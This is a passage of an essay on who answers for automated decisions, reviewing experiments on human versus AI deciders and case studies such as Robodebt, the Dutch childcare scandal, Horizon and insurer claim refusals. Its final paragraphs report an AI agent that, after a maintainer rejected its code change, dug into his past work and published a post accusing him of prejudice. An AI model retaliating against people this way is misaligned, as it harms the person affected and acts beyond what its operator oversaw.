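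These figures can be compared, very roughly, with the example of the 10,000 benefit claims, in which the machine made mistakes in 2 per cent of cases and officials in 5 per cent. In the hiring experiment, each percentage point of wrongful rejections moved choices by about 0.014, so a three-point difference would move them by about 0.04. Having a human decide moved them by about 0.27. If claimants responded in the same way, many would choose the officials despite the 300 extra mistakes. But Wang and colleagues did not test error rates that low, and they warn that their figures are not rates at which any individual would trade one feature for another.

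Claimants' preference for human deciders counts against assuming that they care only about accuracy. But even a strong preference would not show that the office owes them a human decider, because people want many things that nobody owes them.

### Whether appeals matter more when errors are common

The appeal is the clearest test of the two accounts because its practical use depends directly on how often the system is wrong. An appeal can help one in ten qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them, and three in ten when it wrongly rejects 30 per cent. Someone who wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, and expected it to work equally well in both cases, should want it roughly three times as much in the second.

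The other features are harder to interpret. Participants did not know how accurate the human evaluator behind the opt-out would be. The audit checks for unequal treatment of groups, not the overall number of mistakes. A human decider might catch errors, but she also has authority over the result, which people may value for its own sake.

The appeal's effect rose by only 0.001 between the lowest error rate and the highest. Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test, because an ordinary statistical test can miss a change when the data are noisy and so cannot establish that an effect stayed the same. Before examining the data, they decided that a change of less than 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter. They then calculated a 90 per cent confidence interval for the change and checked whether all of it lay within those limits.

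The appeal, the opt-out, the audit and the explanation all passed at 0.05. The interval for the appeal ran from -0.020 to 0.022, so it would have passed even with limits of 0.03.

The results did not fit the error-correction account, which predicts that the advantage of human involvement over an AI deciding alone rises with the error rate. The advantage was 0.285 at an error rate of 10 per cent, 0.289 at 20 per cent and 0.239 at 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues don't conclude from this slight fall that a human decider loses value as mistakes increase, because the fall appeared only at the highest rate and was not statistically significant in a second standard model.

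Participants also slightly preferred a human who received suggestions from the AI to one who chose among applicants the AI had already screened. This preference stayed about the same as wrongful rejections became more common, though it ought to have grown, because only the human who receives suggestions sees the applications that the AI would reject.

This is good evidence against the simple view that people value procedures in proportion to the mistakes they could correct, but weaker evidence that they value respect. Participants may have doubted that a company with so many wrongful rejections would run a decent appeal, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the true error rate was lower than stated. They may also have valued an appeal without working out how often they would need it. Wang and colleagues point out that concern for one's standing, concern for dignity, and distrust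 of unaccountable systems would all produce the same pattern.

The choices were also hypothetical, and participants could not turn down both systems. The appeals required nothing of participants, while real ones take time and effort and may fail. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and were not a representative sample of job seekers.

Applicants can also try another employer, but the woman can't claim her benefit from another office, so she might value an appeal more. Her continued use of the office also wouldn't show that she accepts its procedures. Even among the job seekers, about 8 per cent doubted that employers had a right to decide by AI but still intended to apply to employers that did so.

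### Hearings before AI judges

Other researchers have tested whether people see value in a hearing before a machine. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans to read about a man who, depending on the version, loses a dispute over a $2,500 camera, is refused bail, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. They also varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow.

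In the camera case, a hearing before the algorithm meant that John explained his side to a computer, which transcribed his words. In the story, the algorithm could also assess his credibility and emotions.

Participants thought human proceedings fairer than machine ones. A hearing and reasoning that people could follow each raised the ratings of both. In some comparisons, participants rated a machine that offered these things as no less fair than a human who did not, which the researchers call "algorithmic offsetting". Such a machine could be an improvement for a claimant who would otherwise get no hearing, but the finding compares a better machine procedure with a worse human one.

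The researchers also explored why people rated human judges as fairer. Beliefs about the decider's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the difference than beliefs about whether John had a chance to speak or whether the judge understood him. This seems to favour the error-correction account, but the hiring experiment counts against a simple version of it.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The stories in the first court experiment described both humans and algorithms as highly accurate. If participants still thought the machine less accurate, they did not fully believe what they had read. The job seekers may likewise have doubted that an AI deciding alone would wrongly reject only 10 per cent of qualified applicants. If so, some of their preference for a human came from concern about errors.

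John was also a stranger to the participants, and his loss did not affect them. Reading a short story about a refusal is different from living without the money for weeks. Wang and colleagues improved on this by asking people which system they would want for themselves, but the researchers did not reject anyone. Neither experiment shows how the woman would feel after her benefit stopped and a machine handled her objections.

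In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak reported that people felt more heard by replies written by an AI than by replies from other people, but felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Feeling heard therefore depends on what the reply contains and who the person thinks sent it, and neither guarantees that anyone has understood the person.

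An official might also listen carefully to a claimant who leaves the meeting feeling ignored. To find out whether the office took the woman's objection seriously, someone would have to check whether the third report could have changed the result, regardless of how she felt about the conversation.

### A human with the last word

The three researchers who ran the court experiments and two colleagues later tested a different remedy, in which a human decides after seeing the algorithm's recommendation. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants across two experiments judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The difference in perceived fairness between human and machine disappeared when a human consulted the algorithm but kept the final say, even when the human barely examined the case.

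The researchers warn that this allows "human-washing", in which a token reviewer makes a flawed system look legitimate. A supervisor who approves fifty outcomes in a morning might satisfy most claimants as well as an official who studied each file. An office therefore can't learn from fairness ratings whether its reviewers are answerable for anything, and would have to examine how they work.

The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a survey-based study by Kim and Peng, which found that Americans generally preferred human judges but that members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. People who expect bias from human judges may find a human signature less reassuring, though neither result shows that this explains the differences between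 groups.

*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), a smaller experiment with 264 participants, also found that people rated decisions by a human and an AI together much like decisions by a human alone. They rated AI judges as less fair, both in their procedure and in how they treated people.

Earlier results were less consistent. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) mentions two studies in which adding a human supervisor to an automated system made no significant difference to perceived fairness. In one study, the human supervised every decision, and in the other, only those in which the system had low confidence.

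Researchers studied a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday lets. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then showed 223 participants versions of the system with and without a human involved in the decision. Participants thought the human and machine together were more capable and more benevolent than the machine alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also thought the pair had more integrity. Participants who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also tended to rate the decision-making as fairer.

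The results may be mixed because people care whether the human decides or only supervises. Wang and colleagues suggest this when they compare their findings with one of the earlier studies. It would also fit the court experiments, in which the human had the final say even when she barely used it. If so, people's reactions depend more on who formally has authority than on who did the thinking, although who did the thinking matters more when an affected person wants the reasons for a decision.

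Support for human deciders also varies with the question. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of Americans found it unacceptable to use an algorithm's risk score for people up for parole, and 42 per cent found it acceptable. In Pew's 2023 survey on hiring, most Americans opposed letting AI make final decisions. Such surveys show how widespread the unease is, but not whether people object to expected mistakes, the absence of a person, or something else.

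### Anger at machines and at the organisations that use them

Perceived fairness is a fairly unemotional judgment. Researchers have also studied anger, which is closer to the resentment Strawson wrote about. In 2022, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. This was true even of technology workers in Norway who knew more about AI.

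The accepted manuscript of *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* attributes the difference to people's belief that a machine lacks the motivation to be prejudiced. That fits Strawson's view of resentment as a response to people's attitudes. Outrage increased when participants learned that male programmers at a company with a reputation for sexism had created the algorithm, which gave participants someone's attitude to object to.

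This suggests that many people already treat machines differently from human wrongdoers, though it doesn't prove that machines are unfit to be blamed. It also suggests that philosophers who treat machines differently are not asking for a new way of reacting.

Bigman and colleagues also found that participants were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination when an algorithm caused it. They worry that weaker outrage could make people less willing to act together against such discrimination. Participants also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did.

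Public bodies may not avoid blame as easily. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that respondents held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by humans. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since someone can feel less anger about an injury and still think the organisation must answer for it. The contrast might also reflect differences between companies and public bodies, or between the people sampled.

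Dutch participants assigned more responsibility to the public body when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside supplier had. If the benefits office bought its agent from a company, the woman's neighbours might hold the office less responsible for the same mistake. That seems hard to justify when it comes to who owes her an answer, because the office chose the supplier and stopped her payments, and she has no dealings with the company. The result describes how people assign responsibility, and an office that took it as guidance could lower its share just by outsourcing.

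### Blame for people who follow a machine's advice

When an official signs a decision that a machine recommended, people could blame her less because its advice was misleading, or more because she should have known better. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested this with real money, while most earlier studies of blame had used imaginary cases.

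The researchers first asked 60 people to choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a carbon-offsetting charity received 40. Some chose without advice, while others first read advice to be selfish or generous, written either by a person or by GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. Then 633 Americans, chosen to be representative of the population, learned about the advice and the choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent.

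Participants spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing someone who had been selfish without receiving any advice. They spent 4.35 points if a human had advised the person to be selfish, and 4.33 if an AI had. If the person had been advised to be generous, they spent 6.21 points when the adviser was human and 6.03 when it was an AI. Selfish advice therefore reduced punishment by about a fifth, and whether it came from a human or an AI made almost no difference.

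When Leib and colleagues asked how responsibility should be divided, participants gave slightly more of it to human advisers than to AI ones. On a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser), the averages for people who followed selfish advice were 37.8 with a human adviser and 35.7 with an AI. The researchers treat this result as exploratory. The gap may have been too small for anyone to pay to act on it, or people may have thought about the adviser more when a question mentioned sharing responsibility.

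The experiment suggests that people would treat an official who followed a bad recommendation with some leniency but still hold her mainly responsible. It is less informative about the overworked reviewers described by Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The decision-makers in the experiment had a simple choice that they understood, and they were free to ignore the advice, whereas a reviewer with two minutes for each file may not know that anything is wrong. Participants could punish only the decision-maker, so the results do not show whether they would have preferred to punish the AI's developer or the organisation that supplied the advice.

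The people who decided on the punishment were also onlookers, since the charity had lost money and they had not. In Strawson's terms, they could feel indignation but not resentment. The woman whose benefit stopped might be much harsher on the official than they were, or more willing to listen to the official's explanation.

### Apologies and forgiveness

Spending fewer points on punishment is different from forgiving. Someone can decide that a wrongdoer deserves a small penalty and still resent her, or forgive her and still want her punished. The participants in Leib and colleagues' experiment received no apology and had no injury of their own to forgive.

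Research on machines that apologise often measures trust. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021), Kim and Song had people use an AI adviser for investment decisions. After giving poor advice, the adviser apologised and blamed either itself or something outside its control. Blaming itself restored more trust when the adviser seemed humanlike, while blaming outside causes restored more when it seemed like a machine.

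An office could use such findings to write apologies that keep people using its system. But trust is largely the expectation that the system will work next time. The woman might trust the agent again because engineers have fixed it, yet still think the office owes her an apology. Or she might forgive an official who missed her medical report but never want that official to handle her file again.

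Researchers comparing a system's apology with one that a human gives on its behalf would need to give people the same wording from each source after the same mistake, then ask separately about trust, resentment, forgiveness and whether anyone had acknowledged the wrong. They would also need to consider whether the human had the power to put things right, because people might prefer her apology only as a sign that she could help. If claimants forgave more readily after the system's apology, the office would know which message calmed them, but not whether the system had really apologised, which depends on what an apology requires.

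## What happened when people sought answers from automated systems

Australia's benefits office treated several hundred thousand people much as the invented office treated the woman, though with far simpler software. A royal commission and the courts later obtained the government's documents, and similar records exist for systems in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Because the losses were real, these records give better evidence than experiments do about whom affected people could reach and what they got.

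### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people it might have overpaid, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It took a person's earnings for a year, or for the period her employer had given, and spread them evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than what she had reported and she did not explain the difference, the department demanded money back. Averaging misstates fortnightly earnings when work is irregular. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she had no work.

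In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked her employer for details. Under Robodebt the department planned to deal with 866,857, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. In an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme says employees deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The department did not explain its calculations in the debt notices. People had to prove what they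 had earned as long as five years earlier, although the department had advised on its website that they needed to keep payslips for only six months.

Some people got into debt by cooperating. A network of welfare rights groups told an Australian Senate committee that the first version of the letter asked people to "confirm" their tax information. Many did because the total was right, and the department then averaged that total.

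When the online system failed, the department hired many temporary staff to handle enquiries. These staff often lacked the knowledge to do so, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Anyone who knew the method could easily have told a caller that the department had divided her yearly income by 26. People went without an answer because of how the department had organised its staff and letters, so a more transparent algorithm would not have helped them.

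People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could put their case to a human being, and several members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected the cases of the people who won but ignored the rulings when handling everyone else's. The rulings were easier to ignore because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

In 2019 a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department could have defended averaging and got a ruling on it. Instead, it used other evidence to recalculate her debt as nil, hoping that the case would end. This allowed it to avoid justifying the original claim. A second case, brought by a woman named Amato, ended in November 2019 with a court declaration against averaging, and the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

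### Who answered for Robodebt

Scott Morrison took the Robodebt scheme to Cabinet as a minister and was prime minister by the time it collapsed. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, records that he apologised for the scheme in June 2020. The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Officials had told him that the scheme needed new legislation, and he did not ask why that advice was missing from the later proposal.

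In March 2026 an anti-corruption inquiry cleared him of corruption. He welcomed the result, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), and said that he had relied on wrong advice from his department. His response shifted responsibility to officials, whereas the British court in *Carltona* had allowed officials to decide in a minister's name because the minister would answer for them.

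The same inquiry found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). One had misled another department in 2015 while officials were preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. Neither finding concerned a decision about a particular recipient, so recipients still did not know who had judged them to be in debt.

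The Commission did not refer either person for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence. In 2017, the benefits agency had emptied Felicity de Somerville's bank account, taking A$11,500, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She told a reporter that she was disappointed but not surprised by the Commission's decision. She wanted somebody to face consequences, which is different from wanting the money back or an explanation.

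Compensation took even longer. The government began refunding the debts in 2020, and in 2021 it settled a class action for about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, and the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more. Beach approved the settlement in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme started.

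About 116,000 people registered for the settlement, and only 467 had objected by March 2026. Justice Beach declined to infer anything from the small number of objections, partly because many of the people affected find any official procedure hard to deal with. Some objectors used the form to complain about Robodebt itself, but he said it was not his role to address those complaints. Two mothers spoke in court in memory of their sons. The judge praised their courage, but nothing he heard that day changed his decision.

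The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that automated decisions come with a clear path to review and an explanation in plain language, and that their rules and algorithms be open to expert scrutiny, but not that a human make every decision. It also recommended more face-to-face help for vulnerable people.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

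Officials were much more involved in the Netherlands, but parents fared no better. The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and can reclaim it. For years it treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, or reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros. Around 70,000 parents have since applied for redress, and the government has recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

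From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to help select applications for checking. Amnesty International (2021) reported in *Xenophobic Machines* that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. An official then examined the applications with the highest scores but was not told why they had scored high. Like Herbert, the personnel manager who could not see why a hiring system had rejected April, the official could not have told a parent what had aroused suspicion.

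The model accounts for only part of what happened. Fraud teams also pursued groups of parents for having used the same childcare agency. Officials applied the law on repayment extremely harshly, and the country's highest administrative court supported them until 2019. Parents could write to officials and argue before judges, but some who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. A parliamentary committee described all this in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

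Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and those who lost more can apply for further compensation. In one route, run by the foundation (Gelijk)waardig Herstel, a listener hears the parent's story and helps turn it into a written account, which becomes the basis for calculating the loss.

This gives parents a hearing that the tax authority denied them, but from someone who had no part in the original decision. It is also useful to the many families who no longer have the papers to prove what they lost. Parents may choose the conversation because they want someone to listen or because they think it is the best way to get paid, so we could not tell from the number who choose it which they value more.

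### Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches as their own businesses, had to cover any shortfall. When Horizon wrongly showed that money was missing, many paid it themselves. The Post Office prosecuted others for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were wrongly prosecuted based on Horizon's data, according to BBC News' *Post Office justice measures could include special stamp for victims* (2025).

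People, not the software, made the decisions about sub-postmasters. Investigators questioned them, lawyers chose to prosecute, and juries or magistrates convicted those who had not pleaded guilty. Sub-postmasters who rang the helpline often heard that nobody else was having trouble. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had most of that evidence.

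The public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon system concluded that the organisation's leaders should have realised the system had faults, yet they "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Duff holds that anyone who calls a person to account must be ready to answer to that person in turn. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters account for money that had never gone missing, but gave them no answers about its own system. The sub-postmasters won in the High Court in December 2019, about 20 years after Horizon was first installed, and Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

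Horizon is therefore strong evidence that having humans decide does not guarantee an answer. It also suggests why people might care who gives the answer. The Post Office's chairman, Nigel Railton, has apologised on its behalf, and in a statement published by the Post Office he said that "lots of people made choices over two decades". Fujitsu (2025) repeated its apology through an unnamed spokesperson. Both can count as apologies by the institutions on Cohen's view, but neither statement names anyone who made those choices.

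In September 2025 the Restorative Justice Council, a charity that arranges meetings between people who have suffered harm and those responsible, asked victims what they wanted. It heard from 145 people in two weeks. The charity's chief executive reported their answers in *Rebuilding Trust* (Simon, 2025).

The sub-postmasters wanted full compensation soon, their names cleared, personal apologies, and an explanation of why the organisations had introduced Horizon despite problems in the trials. Many asked to meet senior executives, and also the area managers who had put them out of their branches and the investigators, whom they called "interrogators". They wanted to ask these managers and investigators how they could live with what they had done, a question that a chairman appointed years later cannot answer.

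Others did not want to meet anyone and thought a formal public admission would do more. Some had already attended meetings where representatives avoided their questions. One woman was upset because her compensation letter arrived in the same style of envelope as her prosecution letter.

These 145 people had chosen to attend sessions about restorative justice, and the body that asked them was going to run the resulting programme. A much larger group, 9,100 people, had received more than £1.2 billion from the Post Office and government by the time Railton's *We apologise unreservedly* responded to the inquiry's first volume. So the report shows that some victims strongly want to question particular individuals, but it doesn't show how common that wish is.

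The programme began in April 2026. Victims can meet staff of the Post Office, Fujitsu and the government department responsible, and receive apologies in person. The three organisations have agreed to support it for up to five years initially, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2026). People who do not want a meeting can exchange letters or use a go-between, as the Post Office's *Restorative Justice Council launches national independent programme for Horizon scandal* explains.

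Simon warned that taking part is voluntary for everyone, so a sub-postmaster may ask for her investigator and instead get someone who joined the company last year. The Restorative Justice Council says in *Putting Postmasters at the Centre of the Horizon Response*, an update published a year after the inquiry's first volume, that being heard properly may be enough for some people. It also says redress is essential.

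The inquiry has been slow to finish. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) was still reporting in July on the rest of his final report.

### Humans who were said to have decided

Uber removed several drivers in Britain and Portugal from its app for alleged fraud, which ended their work for the company. They received standard messages with few details. When they sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, the company said that specialist staff had investigated and that more than one employee had to agree before a driver lost access. A lower court accepted this account in 2021.

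In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal judged the staff's part in some of the dismissals to be largely symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them. This brought those dismissals under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the court ordered Uber to explain how it had reached them. Later that year, another Dutch judge held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply properly. The drivers had gone to court in 2020, and three years later they were still disputing whether they had received the explanation they were owed.

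American health insurers say that doctors make or approve their refusals. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, describes how this worked at the insurer Cigna. Software checked whether each test or treatment was on the list approved for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, a company doctor signed the refusal, usually as part of a batch. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

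Cigna replied that the software was simple, sped up payment, and did not stop anyone from getting care because the reviews took place after treatment. The last point affects how much harm the refusals did. But a doctor cannot endorse a judgment about a patient in 1.2 seconds, so even with a doctor's signature, the patient had nobody who could explain why her test in particular was unnecessary.

In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, families say it used a program called nH Predict to cut off care for elderly patients recovering from illness or injury. The program estimates how long a patient will need care. UnitedHealth says the program only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract proceed, because the company had stated in its policy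 documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The following month, a judge in California allowed parts of a case against the insurer Cigna to continue. Neither ruling settled whether the refusals were wrong, and the parties in the UnitedHealth case were still exchanging evidence in early 2026.

The Minnesota ruling suggests one limited way to secure a human decision. If an insurer promises its customers that a doctor will decide, it owes them a doctor's decision, regardless of whether philosophers conclude that respect requires one.

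Patients can also appeal, and those who do often succeed. The health research organisation KFF found that people in private Medicare plans appealed about 12 per cent of refused requests for advance approval in 2023, and that insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82 per cent of the appealed refusals. The appeals probably include the strongest cases, so this does not show that four in five of all refusals were mistaken. The figures also cover refusals made without any algorithm. Still, if so few people appeal, a procedure that corrects mistakes only on appeal will miss many of them.

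### Money, correction and answers

| System | People affected | Who decided | Who answered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | Mostly software | Ministers and officials, at a royal commission | Four years to the end of averaging, eight to the report |
| Dutch childcare benefit | More than 40,000 recognised parents | Officials, partly guided by risk scores | Ministers and officials, before a parliamentary committee | Six years or more for many parents |
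| Horizon | More than 900 prosecuted, and thousands who repaid false shortfalls | Investigators, prosecutors and courts | Executives and staff, at a public inquiry | About 20 years to the High Court ruling |
| Uber | A few drivers in the case | Mostly software, with token review | The company, in court | Two and a half years from claim to appeal ruling |
| Cigna | Patients behind 300,000 refusals in two months | Doctors signing batches | The company, if the patient appealed or sued | Lawsuit of 2023 still at an early stage in 2025 |

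In the three public scandals, people got a full account only after somebody with legal powers forced the institution to produce documents and witnesses. By then the person answering was usually a minister, a chairman or a lawyer, who could explain how the system came about, which Tasioulas would call distal answerability, but could seldom say why anyone had thought a particular parent or sub-postmaster was dishonest.

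A sceptic could read the same history as evidence that people care much more about money and correction than about answers. Horizon's victims mainly demanded compensation and the clearing of their names, and said that restorative meetings must not replace either. The Robodebt class action was about repayment and damages. Someone who cannot pay her rent needs the money she is owed before she needs a conversation. The Royal Commission's recommendations also fit this reading, because a clear right of review would have helped most recipients without giving them a human decider.

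People in these cases often needed an answer to get the money. The Robodebt claimants settled for A$112 million before they knew what officials had known. After they found out, the government agreed to pay a further sum more than four times as large. A sub-postmaster could not clear her name until someone disclosed that Horizon made errors. So even a claimant who cares only about her income has good cause to demand the real reasons for a decision.

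Correction did not satisfy everyone. De Somerville still wanted officials to face prosecution, and some sub-postmasters whose convictions courts have quashed still want to meet their investigators. This supports the view that an apology or an admission has value apart from the money. It does not support the further claim that the original decider must have been human, because the investigators are people and many victims would say that they behaved worse than a machine.

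Inquiries also concentrate on disasters, rather than on automated pension payments that arrive on time or ordinary offices whose staff quietly refuse valid claims. So we cannot infer from these cases how often automated systems leave people without an answer, or whether human offices do so less often. The cases do show that an institution can withhold answers whether software or people make the decisions, and that it may do so for years if the people affected are poor or in disgrace.

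The software was also mostly simple. Robodebt averaged incomes, Horizon kept accounts, and Cigna's program matched codes against a list. An honest official could have explained any of them in a few minutes, but might not know why an AI agent that reads and weighs medical reports reached its decision.

### Prescriptions and agents in 2026

A pilot in Utah uses a more capable system and plans to phase out physician approval of each prescription. Since October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions to patients who have not seen a doctor. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

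The fiftieth patient therefore has a doctor who agreed to her prescription before she received it and can be asked why. The three-hundredth has a doctor who looked at the decision later. The two-thousandth may have nobody who considered her case, although the AI and the cream could be the same. If the early reviews find few errors, the state will have good evidence that the AI is safe, which may be all that most people with acne want. But the reviews are not designed to test whether later patients can get an answer, so they will provide no evidence about that.

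The stakes are low because the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments and a dissatisfied patient can go to a doctor. Utah's arrangement would be harder to defend if it were used to decide the woman's benefit. By checking a weekly sample, the office might discover that its agent was overlooking medical reports, but she would learn nothing from the check unless her file was in the sample and someone told her the result.

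AI agents with no institution behind them have also begun to pass judgment on people. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a change that an AI agent had submitted. The agent looked into his past work and published a blog post that named him and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology.

Shambaugh was a fairly clear example of an affected person, although no benefit or job depended on this. He could address the agent directly and get a reply, which many Robodebt recipients could not do with the department, but he could not find out who was running it. Someone eventually came forward anonymously as its operator and said the agent had been acting largely on its own.
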